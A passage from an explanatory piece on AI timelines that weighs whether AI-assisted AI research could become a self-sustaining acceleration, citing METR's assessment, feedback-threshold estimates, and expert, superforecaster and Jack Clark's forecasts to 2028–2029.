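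A self-sustaining acceleration could also end. Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from a process AI can improve and half from one it can't. Even if AI makes the first process free, the total cost only halves. AI might also become much better at problems whose answers a computer can check, such as making programs run faster, without improving as much at the rest of human work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that current evaluations do not show how much AI systems that are better at research speed up the development of later systems.

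In October 2026, METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI. This assessment is the strongest sign that the feedback is already important, but it does not show that the speed-up could sustain itself.

### How near a date does this support?

Only the measurements from within AI can justify an earlier forecast. Someone who extended Epoch's trend in early 2024 should now expect each further gain to take about half as long as the old trend implied. Even the faster trend can't be used to predict a year for human-level AI, because nobody knows what score on the index corresponds to it.

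The feedback calculation mainly widens the range of plausible outcomes, because the 15% threshold and the 9% estimate are too close, and too uncertain, to rule out either a rapid acceleration in the next few years or none at all. In a 2025 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a far bolder forecast, giving a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

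Human-level AI could also arrive soon without self-sustaining acceleration, if progress continues at its present pace and companies keep buying more computers. The forecast then depends heavily on how long companies can afford to keep doing so.
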